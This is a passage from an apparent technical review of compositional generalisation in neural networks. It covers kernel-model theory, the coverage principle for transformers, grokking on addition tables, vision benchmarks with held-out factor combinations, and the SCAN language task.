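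The formula for m also gave the wrong amounts for convolutional networks, even with the value of S that Lippl and Stachenfeld measured at the start of training. S changed substantially during training, so these networks were not behaving like kernel models with a fixed similarity. S also did not predict the size of the error on addition in a test of 1,800 models built to separate the factors in images of simple shapes. The theory is therefore good at predicting which kinds of mistake a network will make, but not their size.

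### What changes when a network learns its features

The theorem assumes fixed features, and results on the transitive equivalence task show how much that assumption matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on this task. Networks that started with large weights kept their features almost unchanged and failed on new pairs, as the theorem implies. Those that started with tiny weights had to learn their own features, and they succeeded.

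Networks that start from tiny weights tend to end up with few distinct hidden units. A unit that responds to the pair A and B can also serve for B and C if it gives all three items the same weight. It then also responds to A and C, a pair that never appeared in training. The trained units had identical weights for equivalent items. Convolutional networks could also learn the task from pictures of digits, but not when the two digits lay on top of each other.

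Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found a similar contrast on a harder test, where networks had to decide whether two symbols they had not seen in training were the same. According to their approximate theory, a network that learns its features is nearly perfectly accurate after training on five symbols, however many values describe each symbol. For a network with nearly fixed features, they proved an upper bound on the error, which implies that the number of training symbols needed grows no faster than the square of the number of values per symbol. Simulations showed growth of this kind. In a version with CIFAR-100 photographs, however, the network whose features changed most did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

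Feature learning doesn't always prevent shortcuts. The ReLU networks that solved transitive equivalence from tiny starting weights still used the context shortcut on CD-3 and failed. On tasks that a sum can solve, their answers were also sums, so success on such a task doesn't show that a network has learned new features. In *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization*, Lippl (2025) therefore recommends that studies of whether feature learning matters use tasks that no sum can solve.

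Learned features also can't determine which rule is correct when the training data fit more than one. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained models to place items in a space and to represent each relation as a step from one item to another. In one experiment, a step of type z always equalled a step of type x followed by one of type y, but the training facts also fit other rules. A single extra fact ruled these out. Models that then trained on it got 77% to 100% of the other missing facts right, depending on their depth, while models that continued training without it got at most 11%.

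### A ranking with one exception

Storing conjunctions is harmful in the addition task, but a model needs to store them when a rule has exceptions. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) study rankings with a single exception. Suppose there are nine teams, and the training examples show that each team beats the next one in the order, but also that team 6 beats team 4. No ranking can reproduce these results, because teams 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors.

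Cheng and Lippl proved that a kernel model with the same kind of similarity gives each team j a rank r_j and answers

- r_j − r_k for a new pair
- w × (trained answer) + (1 − w) × (r_j − r_k) for a training pair, where w = (1 − 2S) / (1 − 2S + 1/c).

A positive answer means team j wins. The strength of the penalty on large weights, relative to the scale of the similarities, is 1/c. Without a penalty, w = 1 and the model reproduces every training answer, including the exception.

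The exception also distorts the ranks. For S = 0.4 and no penalty, Cheng and Lippl's formulas give these values:

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank without the exception | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.49 | −0.99 |
| Rank with the exception | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.41 | −0.94 |

The ranks inside the loop now run backwards. The model still gets the training pairs there right, because the stored conjunctions outweigh the ranks. But the reversal also distorts comparisons between teams outside the loop, and the model's margin for team 3 over team 7 drops from 0.47 to 0.16. If S is below 1/3, the margin becomes negative and the model wrongly predicts that team 7 wins, even though neither team is part of the exception. The model always gets comparisons between teams on the same side of the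 loop right, such as team 1 against team 3, as long as S is above zero.

A penalty on large weights makes the model less accurate here, although it often improves accuracy on in-distribution data. For new pairs, it has the same effect as a lower S. With S = 0.4, a penalty of 1/c = 0.2 is enough to make teams 3 and 7 tie, and a stronger one puts them in the wrong order. The penalty also reduces w, so the backward ranks have more influence inside the loop. If it is strong enough, the model still gets the exception right but gets 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 wrong, even though it trained on both.

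Cheng and Lippl tested this on four language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, with one to four billion weights. They trained the models further on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win. The models usually ranked new pairs on the same side of the loop correctly. Their accuracy inside the loop and across it varied widely and was sometimes below 50%. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final layer, a stronger penalty made the answer for team 3 against team 7 systematically wrong, as predicted. It also lowered accuracy for team 1 against team 3, though this stayed above chance. Adding teams outside the loop did more harm than making the loop longer.

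The theory did not explain the results with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Restricting training further often improved accuracy inside the loop, whereas a stronger penalty reduced it. The theory also leaves out what a model learned in earlier training, but in the ranking task that had no exception, most models did better with the true order of poker hands than with the reverse order.

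The training data doesn't strictly imply that team 3 beats team 7, since a relation with one exception could have others. Cheng and Lippl defend this standard by checking it on real poker hands, where some hands beat each other in a loop. In most cases, the hand above the loop was more likely to beat the hand below it.

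## How far substituting interchangeable parts can reach

In the transitive equivalence task, networks that learned their own features succeeded by treating equivalent items alike. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds a general account of pattern matching on this ability. In this account, a learner treats two parts of an input as interchangeable if they led to the same answers in training, and swaps one for the other in new inputs. Researchers can use the account to work out which new combinations the learner can answer and how much data it needs.

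### Interchangeable fragments

The inputs are short strings of *tokens*, which are symbols from a fixed list. Each position in the string is a factor, and the tokens are its values. A *fragment* is the content of one or more positions, and its *context* is the rest of the input. Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent*, or interchangeable, if

- the training data contain both of them in at least k identical contexts, and
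- they gave the same answer in every context they shared.

In this section, k is the number of shared contexts, not the number of factors.

A new input is *covered* if it can be turned into a training example by swapping one or more fragments, one at a time, for interchangeable ones. The learner then gives that example's answer. Chang and colleagues claim that if a learner generalises only by substitution, the training data do not constrain its answers to uncovered inputs. This is true almost by definition. The open questions are whether real networks behave like such a learner, and how much data it takes to cover the inputs that matter.

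Dziri and colleagues found that transformers match pieces of computations (subgraphs) from training. Chang and colleagues later added conditions under which this matching succeeds. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, define equivalence between whole sequences of operations instead of parts of an input.

### A two-step task by hand

Suppose a hidden rule takes three letters, a, b and c, each from A to D. The first step, f1, combines a and b into an intermediate letter. The second step, f2, combines that letter with c, so the answer is f2(f1(a, b), c). The learner sees only inputs and final answers. The table shows the answers in the training set, with a dash for each missing input.

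| First two letters | c = A | c = B | c = C | c = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | C | A | – | – |
| CB | C | A | D | – |
| DA | – | A | D | B |
| BC | C | – | – | D |

With k = 2, the learner can find the answer to ADD by substitution. AD and CB share two contexts (c = A and c = B) and agree in both, so they are interchangeable. CB and DA are also interchangeable, because they share two contexts (c = B and c = C) and agree in both. The learner can therefore follow the chain ADD → CBD → DAD to a training example, whose answer is B. B is also the correct answer to ADD, because f1 gives the same intermediate letter for AD, CB and DA. AD and DA share only one context, so the learner can't connect them without CB.

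Nearest-neighbour matching on whole inputs fails here. The closest training examples to ADD are ADA and ADB, which each share two of its three letters, but their answers, C and A, are both wrong for ADD. DAD has the same answer as ADD but shares only its last letter. Substitution finds DAD because it matches fragments by how they behave rather than how they look. It also needs less data, because once the learner knows that three fragments are interchangeable, an answer it has seen for one of them applies to all three.

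In the last row, BC has a different intermediate letter from AD but happens to give the same answer when c = A. With k = 1, the learner would treat the two as interchangeable, and a second chain would lead from ADD to BCD and the wrong answer, D. Setting k = 2 prevents this false match but requires more data.

### How much data full coverage needs

With n tokens, the two-step task has n³ possible inputs, while f1 and f2 are tables with only n² entries each. An input is *in-domain* if both of its steps appeared in training as parts of other inputs. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, a revised version of the work, proved how many random examples a learner needs to cover every in-domain input. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number grows as

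n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that each intermediate result comes from about n different fragments.

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. With N training examples, the chance that a particular input is among them is about p = N/n³. Two fragments with the same intermediate result share a particular context if both inputs are in the training set, which has probability p². There are n contexts, so they share np² on average. When this number is small, the probability that they share at least k is about (np²)^k / k!. Each fragment has about n potential partners, so the number it is linked to is about

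n × (np²)^k / k!.

The learner can't substitute anything for a fragment that has no links. By a known result on random graphs, chains connect all n fragments at about the point where the last isolated one gains a link. This happens when the expression above reaches roughly ln n. Solving for p, ignoring the logarithm and k!, gives p ≈ n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k). Since N = pn³, the learner needs about n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples.

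For k of 2 or more, the proof also shows that with somewhat fewer examples, some in-domain inputs almost certainly remain uncovered. This part requires that two different intermediate results never lead to the same answer in k or more contexts, because otherwise a learner could treat them as the same.

| Tokens (n) | k = 1: n² | k = 2: n^2.25 | Very large k: n^2.5 | All inputs: n³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
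| 50 | 2,500 | 6,600 | 17,700 | 125,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 150,000 | 566,000 | 8 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 5.6 million | 32 million | 1 billion |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful. With k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data requirement by 4.8, compared with 8 for a learner that stores every input. Substitution is therefore a large improvement on a lookup table. Even a learner given the two-step structure from the start would have to see every entry of both tables, which takes about n² ln n random examples. If the entries are random, no method can do much better.

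### Tests on trained transformers

Chang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on tasks of this kind. They used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, with 96 million parameters in most experiments. They filled the tables for f1 and f2 at random and used only 70% of each table's entries in training.

On test inputs that needed one of the other entries, accuracy stayed at 2%, which is chance level with 50 tokens, no matter how long training continued. This confirms that the tables contained no other clues, but it is little evidence about transformers, because any learner would have failed.

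The in-domain results are more informative. With 50 tokens there are about 61,000 possible in-domain inputs (0.7² × 50³). If one shared context is enough to show that two fragments are interchangeable, 5,000 training examples cover every in-domain test input. But the networks needed about 20,000 to succeed, a third of all possible inputs. By the same kind of estimate as above, two interchangeable fragments share about 0.2 contexts on average with 5,000 examples and 3.7 with 20,000. Four times as much data gives about sixteen times as many shared contexts, because both inputs of a pair have to be in the training set.

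"Success" here meant reaching 99% accuracy on the in-domain test within 100 passes through the data after the network had fitted the training set. With longer training, a network can succeed with less data. Chang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes and sorted the test inputs by the largest k at which each was still covered. Accuracy rose much sooner on inputs with a high k than on those with a low k, which lagged even after very long training. Each additional shared context seems to make a real network generalise faster and more reliably, whereas the theorem treats k as a sharp threshold.

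In uneven data, a rare fragment shares few contexts with any other fragment, so the evidence that it is interchangeable with a more common one is weak. This may be one reason networks do badly on rare combinations. Chang and colleagues suggest adding training examples that put interchangeable fragments into the same contexts.

The researchers also looked inside the network that had trained for 50,000 passes. The internal states for fragments with the same intermediate result clustered together, more tightly for test inputs with more shared contexts. Inputs outside coverage formed no clusters. When the researchers replaced one of these states with the state from an input with a different intermediate result, the network's answer tended to change to match. So the network had learned something that works like the intermediate letter in the example by hand, without being given any intermediate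 results in training.

The team measured how the data requirement grows by varying the number of tokens from 50 to 200 in three tasks and fitting an exponent to each. They then repeated the measurements with models of 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Task | Structure | Exponent | Range across model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | f2(f1(a, b), c) | 2.26 | 2.13–2.28 |
| Parallel | f3(f1(a, b), f2(c, d)) | 2.43 | 2.17–2.47 |
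| Three steps | f3(f2(f1(a, b), c), d) | 2.58 | 2.50–2.61 |

The measurements support growth somewhat faster than n², but they aren't enough to determine which k networks use. The two-step exponent is close to the 2.25 predicted for k = 2. However, the researchers located each threshold only to within a quarter, and over such a short range of token numbers, that alone could shift an exponent by up to 0.2. Because of its logarithms, the full formula with k = 1 would also give an apparent exponent of about 2.2 between 50 and 200 tokens.

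Making the model about 20 times larger brought no consistent benefit. As the models grew, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 in the parallel task, which could be measurement error or a small real gain, but it rose slightly in the two-step task. Halving the learning rate or weakening the penalty on large weights made no significant difference. These results fit the idea that the data contain too few shared contexts, because enlarging the network does not add any.

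The theorem covers only the two-step task, so the exponents for the other two tasks are purely empirical. Both of those tasks have n⁴ possible inputs, so an exponent near 2.5 is a larger reduction in data relative to a lookup table than in the two-step task. The three-step fit leaves out some of the larger sizes because they would have needed too much data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) also found that longer chains need more data. They trained similar models on questions with two, three or four steps, and the data requirement grew exponentially with the number of steps. Training on easier questions first reduced the requirement but did not remove it.

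### When one variable acts by two routes

The cost of a trip may depend on which train runs and what the hotel charges, and the day of travel affects both. Chang and colleagues use the term *path ambiguity* when one variable affects the answer by two routes like this. They studied it with the task f2(f1(a, b), b, c), where b is an input to both f1 and f2.

Two fragments with the same intermediate result are now interchangeable only if they also have the same b. In the ordinary two-step task with 50 tokens, each pair (a, b) has about 50 partners with the same intermediate result, but on average only one of them also has the same b. More data can provide more shared contexts for that one partner, but neither more data nor a larger network can create new partners.

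Even with 50,000 training examples out of about 61,000 possible inputs, the network failed to generalise fully within 100 passes of fitting the training data. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba, a network with a different design, showed a similar pattern. A transformer took 36,000 passes to reach 96% accuracy on the in-domain test. Its internal states then clustered by the pair of intermediate result and b, not by the intermediate result alone, so it had in effect learned a separate version of the task for each value of b.

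Chang and colleagues regard this as a failure to form a unified representation, and they suggest that path ambiguity helps explain why language models have struggled with planning. But with random tables, the separation isn't really a mistake. Each value of b has its own random table for the second step, so the intermediate results could be renamed differently for every b without changing any answer. No learner could therefore discover from the training data that an intermediate result under one b is the same as under another. In a real planning problem, the second step would usually follow some pattern across values of b, so the experiment is weak evidence about planning, although it does demonstrate a real limit of substitution.

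### Writing down the intermediate steps

A language model can also write out its intermediate results before it answers, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Chang and colleagues trained networks to do this by adding the correct intermediate tokens to the training answers. With this training, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps all had nearly the same exponent.

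The network no longer has to infer from final answers which fragments are interchangeable, but someone has to supply the intermediate results for training. Each written step is a lookup in a table with n² entries, so a longer chain adds more tables but doesn't raise the exponent. An exponent below 2 is odd, because the training data still have to contain the entries of each table. The short range of token numbers is probably responsible.

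Writing the steps down helped less with path ambiguity. Accuracy improved but stayed below 100%, although the ordinary two-step task reached 100% under the same conditions. The network's internal states still depended partly on b. One reason may be that the second table now has three inputs (the intermediate result, b and c) and therefore n³ entries. Writing down the intermediate result makes the first step easy but does not shrink that table. Written steps also cannot help with an entry that never appeared in training.

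### What random tables leave out

Chang and colleagues filled their tables at random so that substitution was the only way to generalise. Real tasks usually offer other ways, because an operation may follow a general rule, as addition does, and the same operation may occur at several steps. When a network succeeds outside coverage, they take this as a sign that it used one of these. This reading is consistent, but it means that such successes can't refute their account. The account's predictions about how much data a network needs are easier to test.

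A general rule can reach cases that substitution cannot, as addition shows. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on part of the addition table for the numbers 0 to 96, with sums that start again from 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. Changing one number in a sum always changes the answer, so no two numbers are interchangeable and substitution covers only the training examples. Yet in all 30 runs the networks first memorised the training examples and later generalised, with a median accuracy of 1.000 on the missing cells. They did this even though Gu and colleagues had relabelled the rows, columns and sums at random, which made the table look like noise by two standard measures.

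They compared this with random tables in which every symbol still appears exactly once in each row and column. All 24 networks fitted the training cells but got less than 0.14% of the others right, compared with about 1% for guessing. A network can do worse than guessing by repeating symbols it has already seen in the same row or column, which is always wrong. Gu and colleagues also proved that the difficulty applies to any learner, not just networks. If someone picks such a table at random and reveals a fixed share of its cells, a learner's chance of reaching a given accuracy on the rest shrinks to zero as the table grows.

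Other experiments use rules less familiar than addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network to complete a table showing the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. The table covers all 120 rearrangements, and the network sees a random 40% of the entries. Every rearrangement in the test also appears in training, so the missing entries can be worked out only from the rule for combining rearrangements.

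A network may learn some general properties of an operation and not others. The model in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) scored 99% on problems it could solve by reversing the order of two elements, 100% on problems where it had to recognise an element that leaves the others unchanged, and 97% on problems where it had to find the answer by ruling out the other possibilities. It scored only 60.2% on problems that required regrouping a chain of operations.

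A network can also go beyond coverage by reusing an operation, if its design allows this. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on 40,000 single facts, each linking one item to another by a named relation, and on two-step questions, such as who the spouse of a song's performer is. The training questions used only 95% of the facts. The test questions combined facts from the other 5%, which the networks had seen only on their own.

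An ordinary transformer could find the intermediate item in these questions but never completed the second step. Its early layers looked up the first fact and its later layers the second, and training did not require the later layers to store facts that were never used in the second step. A transformer that ran the same four layers at least twice could use one store of facts for both steps, and it learned to answer the test questions. With four repetitions, it learned this only after about 10,000 passes through the data, although it had fitted its training set after about 100. This solution cannot work on the main tasks of Chang and colleagues, because each step uses a different table and the training data never include the result of a single step.

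## Vision tests with held-out combinations of factors

In the tasks with letters and symbols, each position in the input is a separate factor, but a vision network has to extract the factors from thousands of pixels before it can recombine them. To test whether it can, researchers need to know the value of every factor in every picture, so they mostly use computer-generated images, such as Shapes3D, or photographs taken under controlled conditions, such as MPI3D. They then build a compositional test set from combinations that are absent from the training set, although each individual value appears there, and compare the network's accuracy on it with its accuracy on new pictures of combinations that were in the training set.

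A new combination is different from a new value. Suppose the training pictures show squares in sizes 1 to 6 but hearts only in sizes 1 to 3. A heart of size 5 is a new combination of familiar values. A heart of size 9 is outside the training range, so recognising its size takes *extrapolation*. The two need separate tests because a network can fail at extrapolation and still recombine familiar values perfectly.

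### Early tests of separated representations

Many researchers expected networks to handle new combinations if their representations were *disentangled*, meaning that each number tracks one factor. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* with variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from the list. One of their datasets was dSprites, which contains 737,280 small images of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position.

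In the easier test, they left out a small region defined by all the factors together, such as small ellipses at certain rotations in one part of the canvas. In the harder test, they left out every picture with a certain pair of values, such as all squares in the right half of the canvas, which make up a sixth of dSprites. According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, highly disentangled networks passed the easier test and failed the harder one. This makes sense if networks store conjunctions. A network that has stored pairs of values can assemble the missing picture in the easier test, because small ellipses still appear elsewhere on the canvas, but it can't do so in the harder test, because the pair itself is missing.

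Montero and colleagues got the same result when they skipped the compression and fed the true factor values into the part of the network that builds the picture. So even a perfectly disentangled representation is not enough, and at least some of the problem lies in how the network uses it. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory suggests a reason, which is that each later layer can mix the factors again even when the input separates them perfectly.

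Reading the factors from such a representation is also difficult. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes tests in which over 1,000 classifiers had to identify shape and size from the compressed lists produced by several hundred autoencoders. On new combinations of shape and size, their accuracy was often no better than guessing. Linear classifiers did even worse, although they have less freedom to learn a false link between shape and size, so the lists themselves had probably mixed the two factors.

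Another approach gives each object in a scene its own representation. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests one such model, Slot Attention, on pictures of objects in new combinations of features, such as pills in colours that pills never had in training. The model handled these combinations, and after training on a specially designed dataset it could even reconstruct shapes it had never seen. Networks can therefore do more than the results for disentangled autoencoders suggest.

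In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared 17 learning methods by training more than 2,000 models to estimate the factor values in a picture. They tested the models on new combinations of factor values, on values between those in training, and on values outside the training range. The models had moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as Shapes3D, and did much worse on realistic images. When a factor's value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict one inside it. If only one factor was out of range, they still estimated the others fairly well.

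A learner that averages the answers of similar training examples would make the same mistake, because no average of sizes from 1 to 6 can equal 9. The result fits similarity matching but doesn't prove it, since other kinds of learner can also fail to extrapolate.

### More pictures or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh separate the number of training pictures from the number of combinations those pictures show. They use two labelled factors, such as digit and colour, with n values each. In training, each value appears with only m of the other factor's n values.

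The training set covers n × m combinations, and the other n × (n − m) form the test set. Each value appears equally often, and unlabelled factors such as position vary freely.

When two factors had three values each, and each value was paired in training with two values of the other factor, a ResNet-50 scored near 100% on the six combinations it had seen. On the three missing combinations, its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 points to about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Colour had probably become a misleading cue. Each colour appeared with two of the three digits in training, so colour helped to rule out the third, which was always the correct answer in the test. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less, by 3 to 17 points.

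Uselis and colleagues then trained on up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, but accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on missing combinations than on familiar ones. In this experiment, however, each value of either factor was paired with only one value of the other, so no number of pictures could separate the two factors. A repeat on MPI3D is better evidence because each value was paired with two values of the other factor, and more pictures still didn't help.

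Accuracy on missing combinations rose when the researchers gave each value more partners. With the size of the dataset fixed, it also rose when they increased the number of values and left out only one partner for each. This fits the explanation based on misleading cues. If the colour rules out one of three digits, the chance of a correct guess rises from 33% to 50%, but ruling out one of ten raises it only from 10% to 11%, so the network gains little from using colour when there are ten digits.

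The type of network had a less consistent effect. With 40% of the digit–colour combinations in training, a vision transformer scored 71.0% on the rest and the ResNet-50 scored 66.0%. With 80% in training, the transformer scored 94.5% and the ResNet-50 scored 95.1%. On a harder set of abstract shapes with 92% of the combinations in training, the ResNet-50 scored 80.1% and the transformer scored 66.0%. A transformer trained on twice as many pictures scored only 57.3%.

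### Three phases as coverage rises

To see what changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues froze them and trained a new linear layer on pictures of all the combinations. If this layer can identify the values, the network's representation contains enough information to do so, even if the original output layer gets them wrong. They also measured how close the representation was to being linearly factored, meaning that it is the sum of one vector for each value. Their measure, R², is 1 if such sums reproduce the representation exactly and 0 if they do no better than its overall average.

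| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of the new linear layer | Fit to a sum | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | under 80% | poor | about chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | improving | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the network separates the values well enough for a new layer to read them, but the original output layer still makes many mistakes on missing combinations. A red 3 may lie in a different direction from a blue 3, so a boundary that works for blue digits fails for red ones. In the last phase, the vectors for the two factors are also nearly at right angles, so a change of colour hardly affects the reading of the digit. (With an exactly additive representation, two partners per value can be enough, as a later proof shows.)

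These results show that additive structure and accuracy rise together, but not that one causes the other. The 75% figure isn't a universal threshold. When the researchers added more values but kept the number of partners fixed, accuracy on missing combinations rose even though training covered a smaller share of the combinations.

For each network, the researchers picked the training stage with the highest score on the test set itself. Because this choice favours the networks, their failures are more convincing, but their successes are somewhat overstated.

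### CLIP and DINO

Networks trained on large image collections might already have an additive representation. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, two versions of DINO (a family of networks that learn from images without labels) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They froze each network and assumed its representation was exactly additive. They then calculated a vector for every value from pictures in which each value appeared with two partners, and used these vectors to classify the missing combinations.

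The best network exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset, but no network was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, and the newer DINO did best on shape, size and orientation. On MPI3D, all the networks identified colour almost perfectly and shape less well. Their representations are therefore partly additive, and how additive they are depends on the factor.

The researchers also trained small classifiers on the frozen representations, without assuming that these representations were additive. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers with two hidden layers on missing combinations of the abstract shapes.

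| Network | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINO, large transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Across the datasets, all the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed varied combinations. The classifier had never seen the missing combinations, but the networks' pretraining may have included similar pictures. The CLIP experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues controlled for this, but this experiment did not. The scores therefore measure how consistently a network arranges its representation, not whether it can recognise combinations that are new to it.

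### Holding out combinations of three to six factors

Camposampiero and colleagues held out combinations of several labelled factors at once. For each factor, they reserved some of the values. Training pictures contain at most c reserved values, and test pictures contain at least c + 1. If the reserved values in the running example are "blue", "circle" and "sand", then with c = 1 the training pictures show red squares on grass and variants that change one of those values. A blue circle on grass is a test picture. With c = 2, only the blue circle on sand is missing from training. With c = 0, no training picture contains a reserved value, so the test requires extrapolation.

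For each c, the researchers chose the number of reserved values so that about 60% of the pictures were available for training. They trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets. The networks included fully connected networks, several families of convolutional networks and two kinds of vision transformer. An answer counted as correct only if every labelled factor was right. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and for a design with a separate network for each factor.

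| Dataset | Labelled factors | ResNet-18, c = 1 | ResNet-18, c = 2 | ResNet-18, highest c below the number of factors | Separate networks, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (simple grey shapes) | 3 | 11% | 18% | 18% | 76% |
| Cars3D (computer-drawn cars) | 3 | 34% | 51% | 51% | 47% |
| dSprites | 4 | 21% | 87% | 98% | 61% |
| CLEVR (computer-drawn solids) | 4 | 25% | 45% | 72% | 54% |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
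| MPI3D | 6 | 42% | 56% | 96% | 71% |

On familiar combinations, ResNet-18 scored over 90% on Cars3D and about 99% or more on the other datasets. The low scores at c = 1 are partly due to the strict scoring. If a network gets each of six factors right 87% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right about 43% of the time. Strict scoring can't explain why scores rise with c, though, because the number of factors stays the same.

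At higher c, training includes larger combinations of reserved values. With c = 2, every pair of values appears somewhere in training, so a network can treat "blue circle" as a single unit and still pass. With c = 1, some pairs are missing, so it has to separate the factors. Accuracy does not always rise with c. On MPI3D, ResNet-18 scored 95% at c = 3, 66% at c = 4 and 96% at c = 5, and most other designs also dipped at c = 4. The reserved values change with c, and some are probably harder than others.

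At c = 0, almost every score was zero. This is weak evidence about extrapolation, because training never rewards a classifier for choosing a label it has not seen. Schott and colleagues' models estimated numbers and could in principle have predicted values outside the training range, so their failure is more informative.

Camposampiero and colleagues also trained over 3,600 networks on two factors at a time, with only 10% of the combinations held out. The most striking failure was on shape and size in dSprites. Of 18 ordinary network designs, 14 got none of the held-out combinations right, although 13 of those 14 scored over 95% on familiar ones. Random guessing would have got about 6% right, so the networks were systematically choosing wrong answers, as nearest-neighbour matching would. Shape and size were also a difficult pair in other datasets.

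Longer training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as long on three datasets to see whether it would generalise late, as networks do on addition tables. It never did, and in some runs even accuracy on familiar combinations collapsed.

Pretraining on ImageNet usually lowered scores. On MPI3D at c = 1, a ResNet-101 scored 28% with pretraining and 42% without it. This seems to contradict the results for frozen networks, where pretraining helped. The difference may be because Camposampiero and colleagues kept training the whole network, which can overwrite a useful representation that freezing would preserve.

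### Designs that separate the factors

Using a separate network for each factor was the most reliable improvement, but it adds 300% to 600% more weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed *Attribute Invariant Networks*, which have a separate first layer for each factor and share most of the later layers, so a mistake about colour never changes the first layer for shape. These networks add only 6% to 16% more weights, and their average accuracy at c = 1 was 23 points higher than that of ordinary networks. On I-RAVEN, accuracy rose from 11% to 66%, and on CLEVR from 25% to 54%, about the same as with fully separate networks.

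Neither design guarantees success, because the part that identifies shape still receives the whole picture and can use colour as a cue. Both also need someone to name and label the factors. Both designs still did better than a ResNet-50 in a more realistic test on MPI3D, in which the researchers removed the labels for two factors and corrupted labels in 10% of the training pictures. At c = 1, the ResNet-50 scored 38%, an Attribute Invariant Network 47% and separate networks 71%.

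Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, tried to encourage separation without labelling the factors individually. They start from a count of possible internal codes. With m factors of v values, there are (v^m)! ways to give every combination its own code from an equally large set. Only m! × (v!)^m of them use a separate symbol for each factor value. For three factors with two values each, that is 48 out of 40,320. All these codes distinguish the familiar combinations equally well, so good in-distribution accuracy does not single out the 48. (Training doesn't choose codes at random, so the ratio is not the chance of success.)

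A code that separates the factors has a shorter description, and Ren and colleagues tried to favour such codes by repeated teaching. Each new network learns to reproduce the previous network's codes, then trains on the task, and its own codes become the targets for the next network. Each code consists of several groups of numbers, and each group approximately selects one symbol. On Shapes3D, combining repeated teaching with these symbol-like codes reduced the error on held-out combinations, but neither did so alone.

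### From two factors to twelve

If a network always needed 75% of the combinations, a large number of factors would make training impractical. Two factors with ten values each have 100 combinations, so the network would need 75, and about 139 random pictures would contain that many on average. Twelve such factors would require 750 billion combinations and about 1.4 trillion random pictures.

This step is an extrapolation, because the 75% figure comes from experiments with two labelled factors. Other results suggest that which combinations are missing can matter more than what share is missing. Camposampiero and colleagues trained on about 60% of the pictures at every c, yet ResNet-18's accuracy on dSprites ranged from 21% to 98%. On shape and size, most networks failed completely with 90% of the combinations in training. The missing combinations there formed a block at one end of each factor's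 range, while Uselis and colleagues spread theirs evenly over all the values.

If networks mainly need training examples of each pair of values, twelve factors are much less of a problem, because a million random pictures include every pair many times. The results for c = 2, where every pair appears in training, support this premise for Shapes3D and largely for dSprites, but not for CLEVR or MPI3D. However, even the c = 2 training sets contained more than half of all combinations, whereas a million pictures with twelve factors would contain almost none.

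## Language and multi-step tests with held-out combinations

Tests of language and arithmetic can hold out longer combinations as well as new ones, because a sentence or a calculation can be any length, whereas every picture in a vision test has the same number of factors. Researchers usually generate the examples from a small set of rules, so they know exactly which parts and combinations the training set contains.

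### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from only 13 English words. The task is to translate each command into a list of actions, using six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and compared 180 network settings on several ways of splitting the commands into training and test sets.

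| Commands held out for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
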